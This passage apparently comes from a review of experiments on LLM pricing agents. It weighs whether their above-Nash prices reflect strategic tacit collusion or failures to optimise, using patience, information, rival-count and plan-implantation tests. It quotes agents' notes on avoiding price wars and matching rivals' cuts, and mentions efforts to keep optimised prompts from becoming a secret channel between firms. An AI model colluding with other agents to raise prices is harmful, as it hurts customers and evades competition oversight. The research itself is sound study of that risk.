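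| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 0.98 | 131% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.50 | 0.31 | 70% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.25 | 91% | 59% |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | −0.09 | 86% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 81% | 51% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 | −0.19 | 59% | 39% |

The index fell in every row, and the drop was larger than sampling error in every row except Qwen3-4B's. Phi-4 charged about what a fairly successful cartel would in one currency and slightly less than the Nash price in the other.

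A fixed rule can produce such a shift. An agent that always adds 80 cents to its cost charges $1.80 when the cost is $1, which gives a price index of 0.72. When the cost is $10, it charges $10.80, and the index drops to −0.87. Most of the models moved in this direction but much less, so they weren't simply adding a constant. Perhaps they avoid large dollar markups, and so would add 86 cents to a $1 item but not $8.60 to a $10 item.

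The test can't detect every fixed rule. An agent that always adds 80% to its cost has an index of 0.72 in both currencies, as a strategic agent might. So Tran and Yu write that such tests can show that an agent follows a fixed rule, but not that it is acting strategically.

A defender of the strategic view could also object that a repeated game has many equilibria. Multiplying all prices by ten leaves each equilibrium's index unchanged, but the agents may not choose the same equilibrium again. Two agents that coordinate on round numbers might settle on $1.80 in one currency and $15 in the other, and use threats to sustain both prices. To rule this out, a researcher would also have to check how the agents respond to a price cut.

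There is little currency evidence for the two models on which the strategic view mostly relies. Tran and Yu tested GPT-5.2 only in the standard currency. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 in three currencies, but their averages combine all three. The few plans quoted above do show GPT-4 overpricing in each currency. With gpt-oss-20b under the same protocol, the index rose slightly, from 0.13 to 0.24.

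### Stronger and weaker agents compared

In the standard currency, the larger Qwen models charged less. The price index was 2.02 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 1.86 for the 8-billion model and 0.96 for the 32-billion model. Profits rose with size, from 0.81 to 0.89 to 1.39 times the Nash profit. Reasoning also lowered the 8-billion model's index, from 1.86 to 0.50, and raised its profit from 0.89 to 1.31 times the Nash profit.

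Greater skill lowered prices here, but mostly because the weaker models charged more than the monopoly price. Under both explanations, a better agent should correct this error, because doing so benefits the firm whatever its rival does. The explanations differ in their predictions for prices between the Nash and monopoly levels, where the evidence is less consistent. With the P1 prompt, gpt-oss-20b had a price index of 0.13, and more reasoning barely changed it. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, averaged 0.70 in Fish and colleagues' runs. But GPT-5.2 earned less with P1 than the older GPT-4, so profits from high prices haven't risen steadily with capability either.

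Fish and colleagues designed their follow-up study, *EconEvals* (2025), to measure both what LLM agents can do and what they tend to do. An agent that can find a profitable price cut may still tend not to make it, so the differences the study found in how much models overcharge don't by themselves show that ability is the cause.

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tries to improve the agents' instructions without changing the model. It uses a market from *EconEvals* in which customers' sensitivity to price gradually changes. Two agents shared a set of strategic instructions, initially empty. After each round of markets, another LLM read both firms' complete records and notes and rewrote the instructions to make them more profitable. It had to keep them general and could not turn them into a secret channel between the firms.

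After three rewrites, the firms' total profit had not changed significantly, but prices were steadier, the firms shared the profit more evenly, and each firm's profit was closer to the monopoly benchmark than at the start (p = 0.03). If Tian compared each of the three rewrites with the starting point, that result would no longer be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The steadier pricing carried over to markets with different demand that were not used in the optimisation.

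Optimising the prompts for profit did not bring back competition. However, the optimiser had access to both firms' accounts and wrote instructions for both. An instruction that helped one firm take customers from the other would have been much less useful to the optimiser than to that firm. A firm that tuned only its own prompt might well discover undercutting, which is how the P2 agent earned more than its P1 rival in Fish and colleagues' mixed markets.

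In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) calculated the best choices for a purely self-interested player in three short games, including a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on those choices and the reasoning behind them. They trained another copy of GPT-4o on the choices of a moral player, who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

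In a repeated pricing game, GPT-4o trained to pursue its own payoff charged less than plain GPT-4o. Under a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion, plain GPT-4o came close to the monopoly price, while the self-interested version was only moderately above the Nash price. Under a prompt that stressed competition, plain GPT-4o stayed somewhat above the Nash price and the self-interested version charged the Nash price. Lu and colleagues had found that plain GPT-4o cooperated too much in simple games and responded too little to payoffs, so the optimisation-failure view predicts that this training would lower its prices.

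But the training may have taught GPT-4o to ignore the future rather than to calculate better. Each of the three games ends once both players have moved, so a player never has to worry about later retaliation.

The moral version charged even less than the self-interested one. Under the competitive prompt, its price was well below the Nash price, so a firm could have earned more by raising it. A seller that considered only the firms' profits if both charged its price should favour the monopoly price, so the moral version must have been responding to something else, possibly concern for customers. If training on a few games can lower prices by changing a model's attitude, that could also explain the self-interested version's lower prices.

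Each of these comparisons changes more than an agent's skill at optimising. A larger model has probably also learned more about price wars from its training text, and reasoning gives a model more opportunity to predict how its rival will react. In most of the experiments, both firms use the same model, so a seller that is better at finding profitable price cuts also faces a rival that may be better at punishing them.

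Tran and Yu's fixed-rival test comes closer to isolating optimisation skill, because it shows whether a model can find the profitable price cut when its rival doesn't retaliate. The model that passed it, gpt-oss-20b, also priced near the Nash level against a live rival. GPT-4 passed only the easier test with no rival, and charged far more than the Nash price when it faced one.

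## Whether prices respond to patience, information and the number of rivals

If the threat of a price war keeps prices high, prices should fall when researchers add more sellers, hide the rival's prices from the agents or tell them to ignore the future. There is no reason to expect this pattern from an agent that always adds the same markup. But an agent that simply looks for the most profitable price, or follows cues in its instructions, might sometimes produce it too.

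### Patience as a number

Keppo and colleagues stated the discount factor in the prompt as either 0.95 (patient) or 0 (myopic). Most of their agents used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The agents competed in the standard market without seeing the demand formula. A run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row, or after 1,000 periods. The researchers ran each pairing ten times with the DeepSeek model and five times with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025.

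| Pairing | DeepSeek price | Price index | GPT-5-mini price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.801 | 0.73 | 2.312 | 1.86 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.619 | 0.32 | 1.999 | 1.16 |
| Both myopic | 1.472 | 0.00 | 1.046 | −0.94 |
| Both patient, one can't see the rival's prices | 1.576 | 0.23 | 2.087 | 1.36 |

Two patient DeepSeek agents charged 1.80, which is 22% more than the Nash price. A pair with one patient and one myopic agent charged 10% more than the Nash price, and two myopic agents charged almost exactly the Nash price. The myopic pairs are the most informative because they reached that price without knowing the demand formula. The patient agents were the same model in the same market, so it's hard to argue that they charged more because the model can't find a profitable price cut.

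The model might still have followed the textbook association between patience and cooperation without working out how its rival would respond. The experiments used only discount factors of 0 and 0.95, and a more demanding test would include values in between. A grim trigger can sustain a price of 1.80 at any discount factor above about 0.26, so an agent that reasoned this way would have little reason to charge less at 0.5 than at 0.95.

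Memorisation may have helped too, because the main experiments by Keppo and colleagues use the standard parameters, which have appeared in many papers alongside the price of 1.47. They chose unusual parameters for a separate one-period test so that the model couldn't rely on memorised ones. In that test, with the demand formula in the prompt, DeepSeek came within 5% of the Nash price in 88 of 100 answers.

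GPT-5-mini's prices moved in the same direction but made much less economic sense. Two patient agents charging 2.31 each earn about 23.9 per period, barely more than the Nash profit of 22.3 and far below the 33.75 they could earn at the monopoly price. Two myopic agents charging 1.046 each earn about 2.3. Either could have earned 7.9 in the same period by charging 1.33, as an agent told to count only current profit should have done.

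Keppo and colleagues also told patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without saying how. Those agents charged 1.044, almost the same as the myopic ones. Perhaps both instructions led the model to imitate a textbook competitor, which charges little more than cost when products are identical. Whatever the reason, a model can respond strongly to a discount factor without weighing present profit against future profit.

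No threat can restrain a myopic agent, so in Keppo and colleagues' model the price should fall all the way to the Nash level when one seller is myopic. When one DeepSeek agent was patient and the other myopic, the price fell only about halfway. In the run the paper shows in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the myopic one about 1.60.

A patient seller can have a good reason to charge that much even though it can't deter its rival. A myopic rival's best response rises with the seller's own price, so a seller that foresees this can raise both prices by raising its own. In the standard market, the best steady price for such a leader is about 1.64. The rival's best response is about 1.55, and the leader earns 23.7 instead of 22.3. The patient agent's price of 1.65 is close to the leader's best price, though the myopic agent charged more than its best response. This strategy requires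 foresight but doesn't involve punishing the rival. The patient agent may also have arrived at 1.65 by accident, since its notes mention avoiding price wars but don't contain this calculation.

### Patience in words

In March and April 2025, Fish and colleagues ran a test of patience that had a different result. They changed one sentence of P2, the prompt that encourages risky experiments and mentions the benefits of undercutting. In the new version, P3, the agent is told to maximise profits over many periods while recognising that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later", rather than to make long-run profit its top priority.

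The change made almost no difference to prices. In 12 runs with P3, the average price was 1.685 and the average profit was 28.3, compared with 1.689 and 28.6 in the 21 earlier runs with P2. But the agents were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars in a plans file written under P3 as in one written under P2. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the agents think about it more, much as telling people not to think of something makes it harder to ignore.

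Fish and colleagues treat the result as further evidence that supra-competitive pricing is robust, noting that one would expect perfectly rational agents to respond to an instruction to discount the future. But P3 doesn't specify how much to discount it. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 still prefers earlier profits to later ones, and the prompt still refers to profits over many periods. With a grim trigger, a discount factor of only 0.17 is enough to sustain a price of 1.70, about what these agents charged. A fully strategic agent could therefore value next period's profit at a quarter of today's, comply fully with P3 and keep its price unchanged.

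The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Keppo and colleagues compared almost full patience with none, while P3 may have required hardly any change. They also expressed patience as a number, which leaves less room for interpretation than a general preference for earlier profit. P3 appears alongside instructions to experiment and to remember the gains from undercutting, and those instructions may have affected the price more than the remark about timing did.

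The models also differ. GPT-4 lacks the DeepSeek model's extended reasoning, and in the simple games that Akata and colleagues studied, it didn't adjust to the probability that a game would continue. GPT-4 may therefore not respond to patience even when the instruction is clear. Telling GPT-4 agents to count only today's profit would test this much better than P3 did.

### When one seller can't see the other's price

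Keppo and colleagues varied information by keeping both DeepSeek agents patient but stopping one of them from seeing its rival's prices. The average price fell to 1.576, only 7% above the Nash price. In their model, the informed seller is the one with an incentive to cheat, because its rival can't detect a price cut and punish it.

Their detailed run fits this prediction. The seller without price data settled on 1.60 at the start and held it. The informed seller first tried to charge more. After noticing that its rival never reacted, it undercut the rival at 1.55. Against a rival charging 1.60, the most profitable price is about 1.53, and 1.55 earns nearly as much.

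The informed seller cut its price, as a strategic agent should when a cut is safe. But an agent with no idea of punishment would also have found this cut, since its rival's constant price made the profits from different prices easy to compare. The starting point may also have mattered, because the uninformed seller chose 1.60 before it knew anything about the market, so the pair never had a high price to defend. A stricter test would let two agents settle at 1.80 and only then tell one of them that the other can no longer see its price.

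Bichler and colleagues changed the agent's interface one part at a time, using Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. Their first agents read a raw record of both firms' prices and named one price each period. In the standard market, these agents charged about the monopoly price. They still did so when they had to assign probabilities to 21 possible prices instead of naming one, as long as they could see the raw record. The high prices therefore didn't depend on the form of the agent's answer.

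What the agent could see mattered much more. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price index, and replacing the raw record with a summary had a similar effect. Doing both lowered the index further, and it fell to 0.13 when the agents also set probabilities and updated them only every 50 periods. Just shortening the raw record didn't lower prices. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely when the researchers changed what the agents saw.

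Hiding the rival's price has the effect that the strategic view predicts. The effect of the summary is harder to interpret. The summary lists how often the agent charged each price and what it earned on average at that price, but not the order of events. The agent can no longer see that its price cut came just before its rival's, which makes a price war harder to recognise. But the summary also makes the profits from high and low prices easier to compare, so an agent that had merely overlooked a profitable cut would lower its price too.

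The agents' notes changed along with their prices. When agents saw a raw record with the rival's prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the rival, with ideas such as avoiding price wars or holding a high price for the rival to follow. When they saw a summary without the rival's prices, only 3–6% did. Some of this difference arises because an agent that can't see its rival has little to write about it. But some agents with the full record rejected a profitable price cut on the grounds that it would lead the rival to charge less later, which is the reasoning the strategic view attributes to them.

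### A search rule that reproduces the low prices

Bichler and colleagues then asked whether they could replace the agents that saw only summaries with a simple formula. They studied these agents in a market with identical products, where each unit costs 0.10, customers pay at most 0.36 and the cheapest seller gets every customer. The agent chooses among 21 prices, 0.013 apart, and updates its probabilities every 25 periods. Their formula, downward-biased belief search, gives each price k a score:

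score(k) = v(k) − a × f(k) − b × (number of steps by which k exceeds m)

Here v(k) is the average profit the agent has earned at price k, with recent periods counting more. The term f(k) measures how often price k has recently failed to win any customers, and m is the price the agent has charged most often recently. Prices at or below m get no penalty from the last term. The formula turns the scores into probabilities, adds a small chance of trying slightly higher prices, and blends the result with the prices the agent has been charging.

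Suppose the agent has mostly charged 0.23 and its rival starts charging 0.22. The agent now sells nothing at 0.23, so its average recorded profit at that price falls. If it has also tried 0.21 and won the whole market, the score for 0.21 rises and the agent charges that price more often. A much higher price might also have been profitable, but the last term in the formula makes the agent less likely to try it. When the researchers fitted the formula to the agents' choices, the penalty for failure, a, was close to zero. The downward drift in prices came almost entirely from the last term.

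The researchers tested the formula on runs they hadn't used to fit it, with a copy of the agent and several learning algorithms as rivals. Its predictions of the agent's final average price were off by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.033 to 0.074 for the other rules they tried. They added the blending step after noticing that an earlier version undercut too often, but they estimated the strength of the blending only from the fitting runs.

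The formula doesn't include the rival's plans or anything that happens after the next update, so strategy isn't needed to explain these agents' low prices. The model may still be capable of strategy, since an agent that never sees its rival's price would have little opportunity to use it.

The formula also poses a problem for the optimisation-failure view. Gemini 3 Flash reached competitive prices through a crude search based on its own profits, but kept prices high when it had more information. It would be odd if the extra information had made it worse at finding a profitable cut. Undercutting is unusually easy to discover in this market, though, because the smallest possible cut from a shared high price almost doubles a seller's profit.

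The formula doesn't describe the agents with the full record, and Bichler and colleagues suspect that those agents do consider how the rival will respond. In one run, such an agent faced a scripted seller that raised its price one step after every period with a sale and lowered it one step after every period without one. From period 3 on, the agent charged the same price as its rival in every period. Copying the rival's previous price would have left it one step behind, so it must have anticipated each rise or kept raising its own price at the same rate. By period 21, both had reached the price ceiling of 0.36, where they stayed and split the market.

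The agent showed good foresight, but it could have earned more than the 130 per period it made at the ceiling. Cutting its price by one step would have earned it 247 for one period, and the rival would have responded by coming down one step. The agent could then have matched that price for one period, earned 123.5, and let the rival climb back before cutting again. Alternating like this would have averaged about 185 per period. The agent seems either to have overestimated the risk of cutting or never to have tried it.

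Hiding prices doesn't always restore competition. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that had the full record with one that set probabilities from summaries, this time updating every period. When each could see the other's prices, they settled near the ceiling. In the last 100 periods, the first agent charged 0.36 every time, even though its rival undercut it by one step in a third of those periods and took the whole market. When the second agent couldn't see its rival's price, the average market price fell to 0.26, still far above the cost of 0.10.

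The first agent kept its price at the ceiling while its rival repeatedly undercut it, and it ended up with only 34% of the profit. This behaviour is hard to explain as a punishment strategy. An agent may tolerate small cuts to avoid a price war, but doing so gives its rival a reason to continue. Each of these pairings was run once, so the result shows only that prices can stay high without retaliation.

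### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also tested groups of three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents. They measured every price increase against 1.47, the Nash price with two sellers. But as the number of sellers grows, the Nash price falls, while the monopoly price rises because there are more products to choose from. The table therefore uses separate benchmarks for each number of sellers, which follow from the demand formula.

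| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | DeepSeek price | Price index | Discount factor needed for the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

Keppo and colleagues say collusion fails with five sellers, because prices never met their convergence rule and ended up only 3% above their benchmark of 1.47. But those prices were about 15% above the correct Nash price, and even this figure is conservative because it uses the lowest of the five prices in the final period. The convergence rule is also harder to meet with five sellers, because one seller pricing differently is enough to break it.

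The overall decline fits the claim that threats work less well with more rivals, but the incentives to collude can't explain it. The agents' discount factor was 0.95, well above the 0.62 that a grim trigger needs to sustain the monopoly price with five sellers. Keppo and colleagues suggest, more plausibly, that agreement is difficult when each agent is uncertain what so many others will do.

Prices may also fall with more sellers because a profitable cut becomes easier to find. From the monopoly price, the best cut raises a seller's current profit by 22% with two sellers, about 50% with three, and roughly 100% with five. An agent that sometimes experiments would be more likely to detect the larger gain, even if it did not account for retaliation. Some bandit algorithms charge high prices without making threats, and those high prices largely disappear with more than three sellers.

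Neither explanation accounts for why the markets with three sellers reached exactly the monopoly price of $2.00. The agents might have coordinated perfectly, but they might also have chosen $2.00 because it is a round number and twice the cost. One agent justified the price by saying that it matched its competitors' prices. Running the same market in another currency would help to show whether the agents colluded or picked a convenient number.

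In their market with identical products, Bichler and colleagues also found no steady decline in price as sellers were added. Three agents with the full record averaged a market price of 0.26 over the last 100 periods, but four held the ceiling of 0.36 from period 74 on. When three-firm markets combined such agents with ones that set probabilities from summaries, prices fell close to the competitive level. These are again single runs, so chance may explain why four sellers charged more than three, but they suggest that the kind of rival can matter more than the number.

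### Rivals of a different kind

Keppo and colleagues paired a patient DeepSeek agent with a Q-learning agent that had already trained against another Q-learning agent. The prices never converged. At the end of the runs, the lower of the two prices averaged 1.51 when the Q-learning agent had stopped learning and 1.58 when it was still learning. Keppo and colleagues explain that the DeepSeek agent tried to signal cooperation by keeping its price steady, but the Q-learning agent couldn't interpret the signal.

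The Q-learning agent might have done just as badly with any new partner. Its price index with the frozen agent was about 0.07, close to the 0.13 that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found for re-matched pairs of Q-learning agents. But Fish and colleagues reported that prices stayed high when an LLM faced a Q-learning algorithm, so it remains unclear whether any new partner would have had the same effect.

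Algorithms that learn faster can exploit an LLM that keeps its price high. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, an LLM agent with the full record faced an algorithm that used the agent's price to work out what every other price it could have charged would have earned. The algorithm priced one or two steps below the agent and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. The agent gave up its high price only after about 200 periods, which is a very slow response if it was trying to deter undercutting.

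Differences in model size had almost no effect on the price. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a 14-billion-parameter version, the average price was 1.775, close to the 1.801 for two large models, although prices took more than twice as long to converge. In the run they describe, the larger model's output included 97 mentions of avoiding price wars in the first 344 periods. Its price eventually settled at about 1.75, just below the smaller model's 1.80.

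The larger model earned about 34.3 per period at those prices, but it could have earned 36.4 by cutting its price to 1.61 if its rival had not changed its own. It could find the Nash price when it was myopic, so it could probably have found this cut too. Its higher price and its notes both fit the strategic view better than a failure to optimise. But the smaller model tolerated the undercutting it faced, and nobody tested whether it would have punished a larger cut.

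## Whether fear of a price war causes the high prices

Keppo and colleagues' patient and myopic agents gave different reasons for their prices. In the market that paired one of each, the patient agent wrote in period 52 that $1.65 was optimal and that it was "avoiding price wars with the opponent". The myopic agent wrote in period 4 that it would consider pricing slightly below its rival if the rival raised its price.

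Both statements fit the prices the agents charged, but they don't show that fear of a price war made the patient agent charge more. An LLM generates its reply in order, and pricing agents usually write an explanation before the price, so the explanation can influence the price, but it may not. The model could have chosen $1.65 because it was close to recent prices, then described the choice in the language business writers use for such prices. To find out, researchers have to change the explanation and see whether the price changes.

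### Sentences about price wars

Fish and colleagues first measured how often their GPT-4 agents wrote about price wars. They split the plans from their 42 main markets into 88,419 sentences, counting each bulleted item as a sentence, and found "price war" or "pricing war" in 239 of them. About 60% of the 239 came from agents given P1, the prompt that led to higher prices, although these agents wrote slightly fewer sentences overall than agents given P2, the prompt that mentions undercutting.

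An agent that mentions a price war could be planning to start one. To separate the two intentions, the researchers used sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, here 3,072 of them, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. One can think of each list as an arrow and compare the directions of two arrows, u and v, with a measure called cosine similarity:

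similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom divides out the arrows' lengths. A similarity of 1 means the arrows point the same way.

The researchers averaged the embeddings of four sentences such as "We should avoid a price war" to make an "avoid" reference, and four such as "We should start a price war" to make a "start" reference. They then compared each of the 239 sentences with both references. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, a sentence at (3, 4) would have a cosine similarity of 0.96 to an "avoid" reference at (4, 3) and 0.60 to a "start" reference at (5, 0), so it would count as avoiding. Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer to "avoid", and about 60% of those came from P1 agents.

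This method classifies every sentence as being about either avoiding or starting a price war, even a neutral remark about watching for one. The larger problem is that fewer than 1% of the 25,200 plans from the 42 markets mentioned a price war, so the agents seldom wrote down any such fear, even if they felt it most of the time.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model. It wrote 1,610 sentences about price wars in the same number of markets, far more than GPT-4. P1 agents wrote 73.5% of the sentences closer to avoiding a price war, and P2 agents wrote 69.7% of those closer to starting one. Given the overall split between the prompts, these percentages imply about 860 sentences closer to avoiding a price war and 750 closer to starting one. Unlike GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore wrote about starting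 price wars nearly as often as about avoiding them, although Garra used a different embedding model, which may account for part of the difference.

The agents' wording was again correlated with their prices. Under P1, 76% of the DeepSeek markets ended above the Nash price, compared with 29% under P2. But the prompt could have changed the wording and the prices separately. P2 tells agents to consider aggressive options, which might lead them both to write more aggressively and to charge less.

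### What else the agents planned

Because so few sentences mention price wars, Fish and colleagues also sorted all 88,419 sentences into 20 groups. They compressed each sentence's embedding from 3,072 numbers to 20, which kept half of the variation, and then used a standard method called k-means. This method starts with 20 centres, assigns each sentence to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its sentences, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Each group contained between 2.5% and 9.1% of the sentences. GPT-4o then summarised the ten most central sentences of each group in a four-word label.

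The group of sentences most typical of P2 was labelled "Continue undercutting competitor's price", while the group most typical of P1 was about keeping prices within the same profitable range. In general, P2 agents wrote more about exploring and undercutting, and P1 agents wrote more about sustaining prices and reacting to the competitor. In the DeepSeek markets, Garra found that the group most typical of P1 contained sentences about cooperation and stability and was almost nine times as common under P1 as under P2.

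Fish and colleagues read the emphasis on a profitable range as consistent with avoiding price wars. It is equally consistent with a failure to optimise, since an agent that has stopped searching would also plan to stay in a range that has been profitable so far. Another group typical of P1 was about reducing production costs, which the agents couldn't do. So the plans aren't all careful strategy, and sorting them can't show which parts affected the price.

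### Replacing an agent's plans

To test for cause and effect, Fish and colleagues developed a method they call implantation. They rerun a simulated market from an earlier period with one thing changed, which is impossible in a real market.

The researchers first chose three sentences from P1 plans that were especially close to the "avoid" reference. One begins "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". They then reset a finished market to just before one of its early periods, from period 2 to period 13. They kept the agent's prompt and the market record up to that point, but replaced everything in its plans file with one of the three sentences. They also emptied its insights file, in case anything in it contradicted the new plan. GPT-4 then set a price for that period, which they compared with the price from the original run.

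They did this with all three sentences in each of the 12 periods, for both agents in all 42 markets, which makes 3,024 comparisons. The implanted sentences raised the price by 0.039 on average (p < 0.0001).

They also ran the test in the opposite direction, implanting four sentences from the group about undercutting, including one that begins "Test marginal undercutting of competitor's pricing in the next few rounds". Across 4,032 comparisons, these sentences lowered the price by 0.038. The table shows the average price changes in standard units, with the difference between the two implants in the last row.

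| Implanted plan | All markets | P1 markets | P2 markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the rival | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |
| Difference | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.083 |

The price-war sentences had a larger effect in P2 markets, and the undercutting sentences had a larger effect in P1 markets. Fish and colleagues conclude that P1 agents are already inclined to avoid price wars, even when they don't write about them, so telling them to adds little.

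The last row of the table gives this reading some support. Changing the plan from undercutting to avoiding a price war raised prices about equally under both prompts. But the original P1 prices were already about 70% of the way from the undercutting price up to the price-war-avoidance price, while the original P2 prices were only about 30% of the way. P1 agents therefore already priced much as they would with a plan to avoid a price war. They may have done so for another reason, though, such as a habit of staying near prices that had worked.

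### How much the implants explain

The implants raised prices by only 0.039. The gap between the Nash and monopoly prices is 0.45, so this moved the price index by about 0.09. The effect was largest in P2 markets, but even there the rise of 0.058 was only about a quarter of the 0.22 by which P2 agents overcharged at the end of their runs.

The sentences that agents wrote themselves can explain even less. If each raised the next price by 0.039, and fewer than 1% of plans contained one, they would raise the average price by less than 0.0004. Fear of price wars could matter much only if it influenced the agents without appearing in their plans. Fish and colleagues suggest that it does, but counting sentences in the plans can't confirm this.

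The test of patience also suggests that talk of price wars is a poor guide to prices. The instruction to prefer earlier profit made such talk more common but left the average price almost unchanged. It would be quite a coincidence if greater concern about price wars had raised prices by the same amount as the instruction lowered them.

A small effect on one price could still grow over a run. The researchers measured only the next price after the implant, so we don't know whether the rival would have raised its price too, or whether the agent would have kept the implanted sentence when it rewrote its plans. The timing also matters, because agents in periods 2 to 13 have little price history and may rely heavily on their notes. The high prices that need explaining come from the last 50 periods, when each agent can see 100 periods of prices and profits.

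The p-value probably overstates how precise the result is. The 3,024 comparisons come from only 42 markets and use each original price three times, so they aren't independent.

### Fear or obedience

Implanting text changes more than the agent's view of price wars. It also deletes the old plan and empties the insights file. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate combines the effects of the new plan and the empty file. Losing accumulated notes can affect pricing by itself, as it did in their test with a single seller. They also made the GPT-4 calls with implanted text in September and October 2024, about nine months after the original runs. They used a fixed release of the model, so any change over that time should be small, but they could have measured it with a rerun in which nothing was replaced.

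None of this can explain why one set of implants raised prices and the other lowered them, because both sets emptied the insights file, deleted the old plan and used the same markets in the same months. The content of the new plan must therefore have affected GPT-4's prices.

The agent may have charged more because it was following instructions, not because it feared a price war. As well as a reason, the implanted sentences contain instructions to avoid drastic price drops and to avoid constantly undercutting the competitor. An agent that did whatever its plans file said would charge more after reading these sentences, and less after reading the ones encouraging undercutting, even if it had no expectation of how its rival would react.

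LLM agents respond to text that doesn't change the economics of the market. In seven markets with P1, Garra added a warning to the prompt that the market was being monitored. The warning brought no fines, but the average price was 1.58, compared with 1.73 in seven markets without the warning.

A cleaner test would add one sentence at a time to the agent's plans, leaving its insights and the rest of its plans unchanged. It would also start from markets that had settled at a high price, where an agent could gain in the short run by undercutting.

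| Added sentence | What it isolates | Obedient agent | Patient strategic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chance, and any change in the model | Same price | Same price |
| "Avoid large price cuts." | An instruction without a reason | Keeps its price high | May ignore it if a cut looks safe |
| "The competitor matches every price cut in the next period." | A belief without an instruction | No clear change | Keeps its price high |
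| "The competitor never changes its price." | The opposite belief | No clear change | Cuts its price |

The last two sentences are the most useful, because neither tells the agent what to charge. If only the second row changed an agent's price, the agent would be following instructions. The researcher could then repeat the test with an agent told to consider only current profit. If fear of a price war causes the high prices, the sentence about a rival that matches cuts should no longer keep that agent's price high, because the rival's response would only affect later profit.

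Tran and Yu ran a similar test with GPT-5.2, but they tested retaliation. They recreated a market in which both firms had settled at about $1.81, kept the price history and notes the same, and changed only the sentence that stated the goal. One firm then cut its price by 10%. With the original goal of long-run profit, the other firm matched the cut in full. With the goal of current profit, it lowered its price by about 40% as much, roughly what a seller would do if it weren't trying to punish the cut. The notes in both versions contained a plan to match price cuts, so GPT-5.2 doesn't simply carry out whatever its notes say.

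This gives some support to the strategic view, but it comes from only four price cuts in a single market. GPT-5.2 may also have disregarded its notes because they conflicted with its top priority, without predicting what the rival would do later. The test also doesn't show why GPT-5.2 avoids cutting its own price. Testing that would require changing the goal in the same way and checking whether the agent starts to undercut.

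### Agents that write about price wars but don't fight them

If written concern about price wars reflects a real strategy, agents that express it should behave differently from agents that don't. Tran and Yu searched the text their agents produced for "price war" and words beginning with "retaliat", then compared the results with how each agent responded to a price cut by its rival. They define retaliation as lowering the price by more than a seller maximising current profit would.

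| Agent | Share of responses with these words | Same, when only current profit counts | Retaliates against price cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 2% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5% | – | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5% | – | No |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 15–16% | 9–12% | No |
| Mistral-7B | 9% | 7% | No |

Only GPT-5.2 both wrote about price wars and retaliated against price cuts. Qwen3-8B wrote about price wars in up to 16% of its responses but didn't retaliate. It also wrote about them almost as often when its instructions said that future profit didn't count. An agent that doesn't value future profit has no reason to worry about a later price war, so its remarks were probably stock phrases about pricing.

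The shares aren't perfectly comparable, because OpenAI hides its models' reasoning. For open-weight models, the search includes long reasoning traces, which offer more chances for a match. GPT-5.2's 46% is more striking because it was reached without them.

When Tran and Yu told GPT-5.2 to count only current profit, its price fell and it mentioned price wars less. The average price index was 0.01 in six sessions with this goal, compared with 1.23 in the eight sessions with the long-run goal. This is some of the best evidence that GPT-5.2's high prices depend on whether it considers future profit. It also shows that the model can find the Nash price without being given the demand formula, so inability can't be the main reason it charges more in other sessions. But changing the goal's wording altered GPT-5.2's prices, notes and retaliation together. Fear of a price war could have caused the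 high prices, or the instruction to think about the long run could have produced both the fear and the high prices.

GPT-5.2 also wrote specific rules, such as "If competitor cuts price vs last round: match the cut immediately next round" in one plan. Tran and Yu found rules for matching a lower price in 9 of the 16 final plans written with the long-run goal and 3 of the 12 written with the current-profit goal. Outside the long-run GPT-5.2 sessions, such rules mostly covered prices near the Nash price, where matching a rival is close to the most profitable response anyway. A rule that could be a threat at higher prices can therefore be ordinary competition near the Nash price.

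Agents can also follow a rival's price cuts without writing about price wars. Qwen3-32B used none of the search terms, but after some of the rival's cuts it lowered its price by more than current profit would justify. It did this about as much when only current profit counted, which suggests it was copying the rival.

The gap between words and actions was widest in Tran and Yu's trading experiment, where two traders who know an asset's value would earn the most if both kept their orders small. In one version, Qwen3-8B traders could send each other a short message every period. About 80% of the messages proposed acting together, excluding those that said the asset was worth nothing that period. One read, "V is positive. Let's buy in coordination to maximize profit." But buying together pushes the price up against both traders, and these pairs traded far more aggressively than ordinary competitors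 would, rather than holding back as a cartel would. None of the traders threatened the other.

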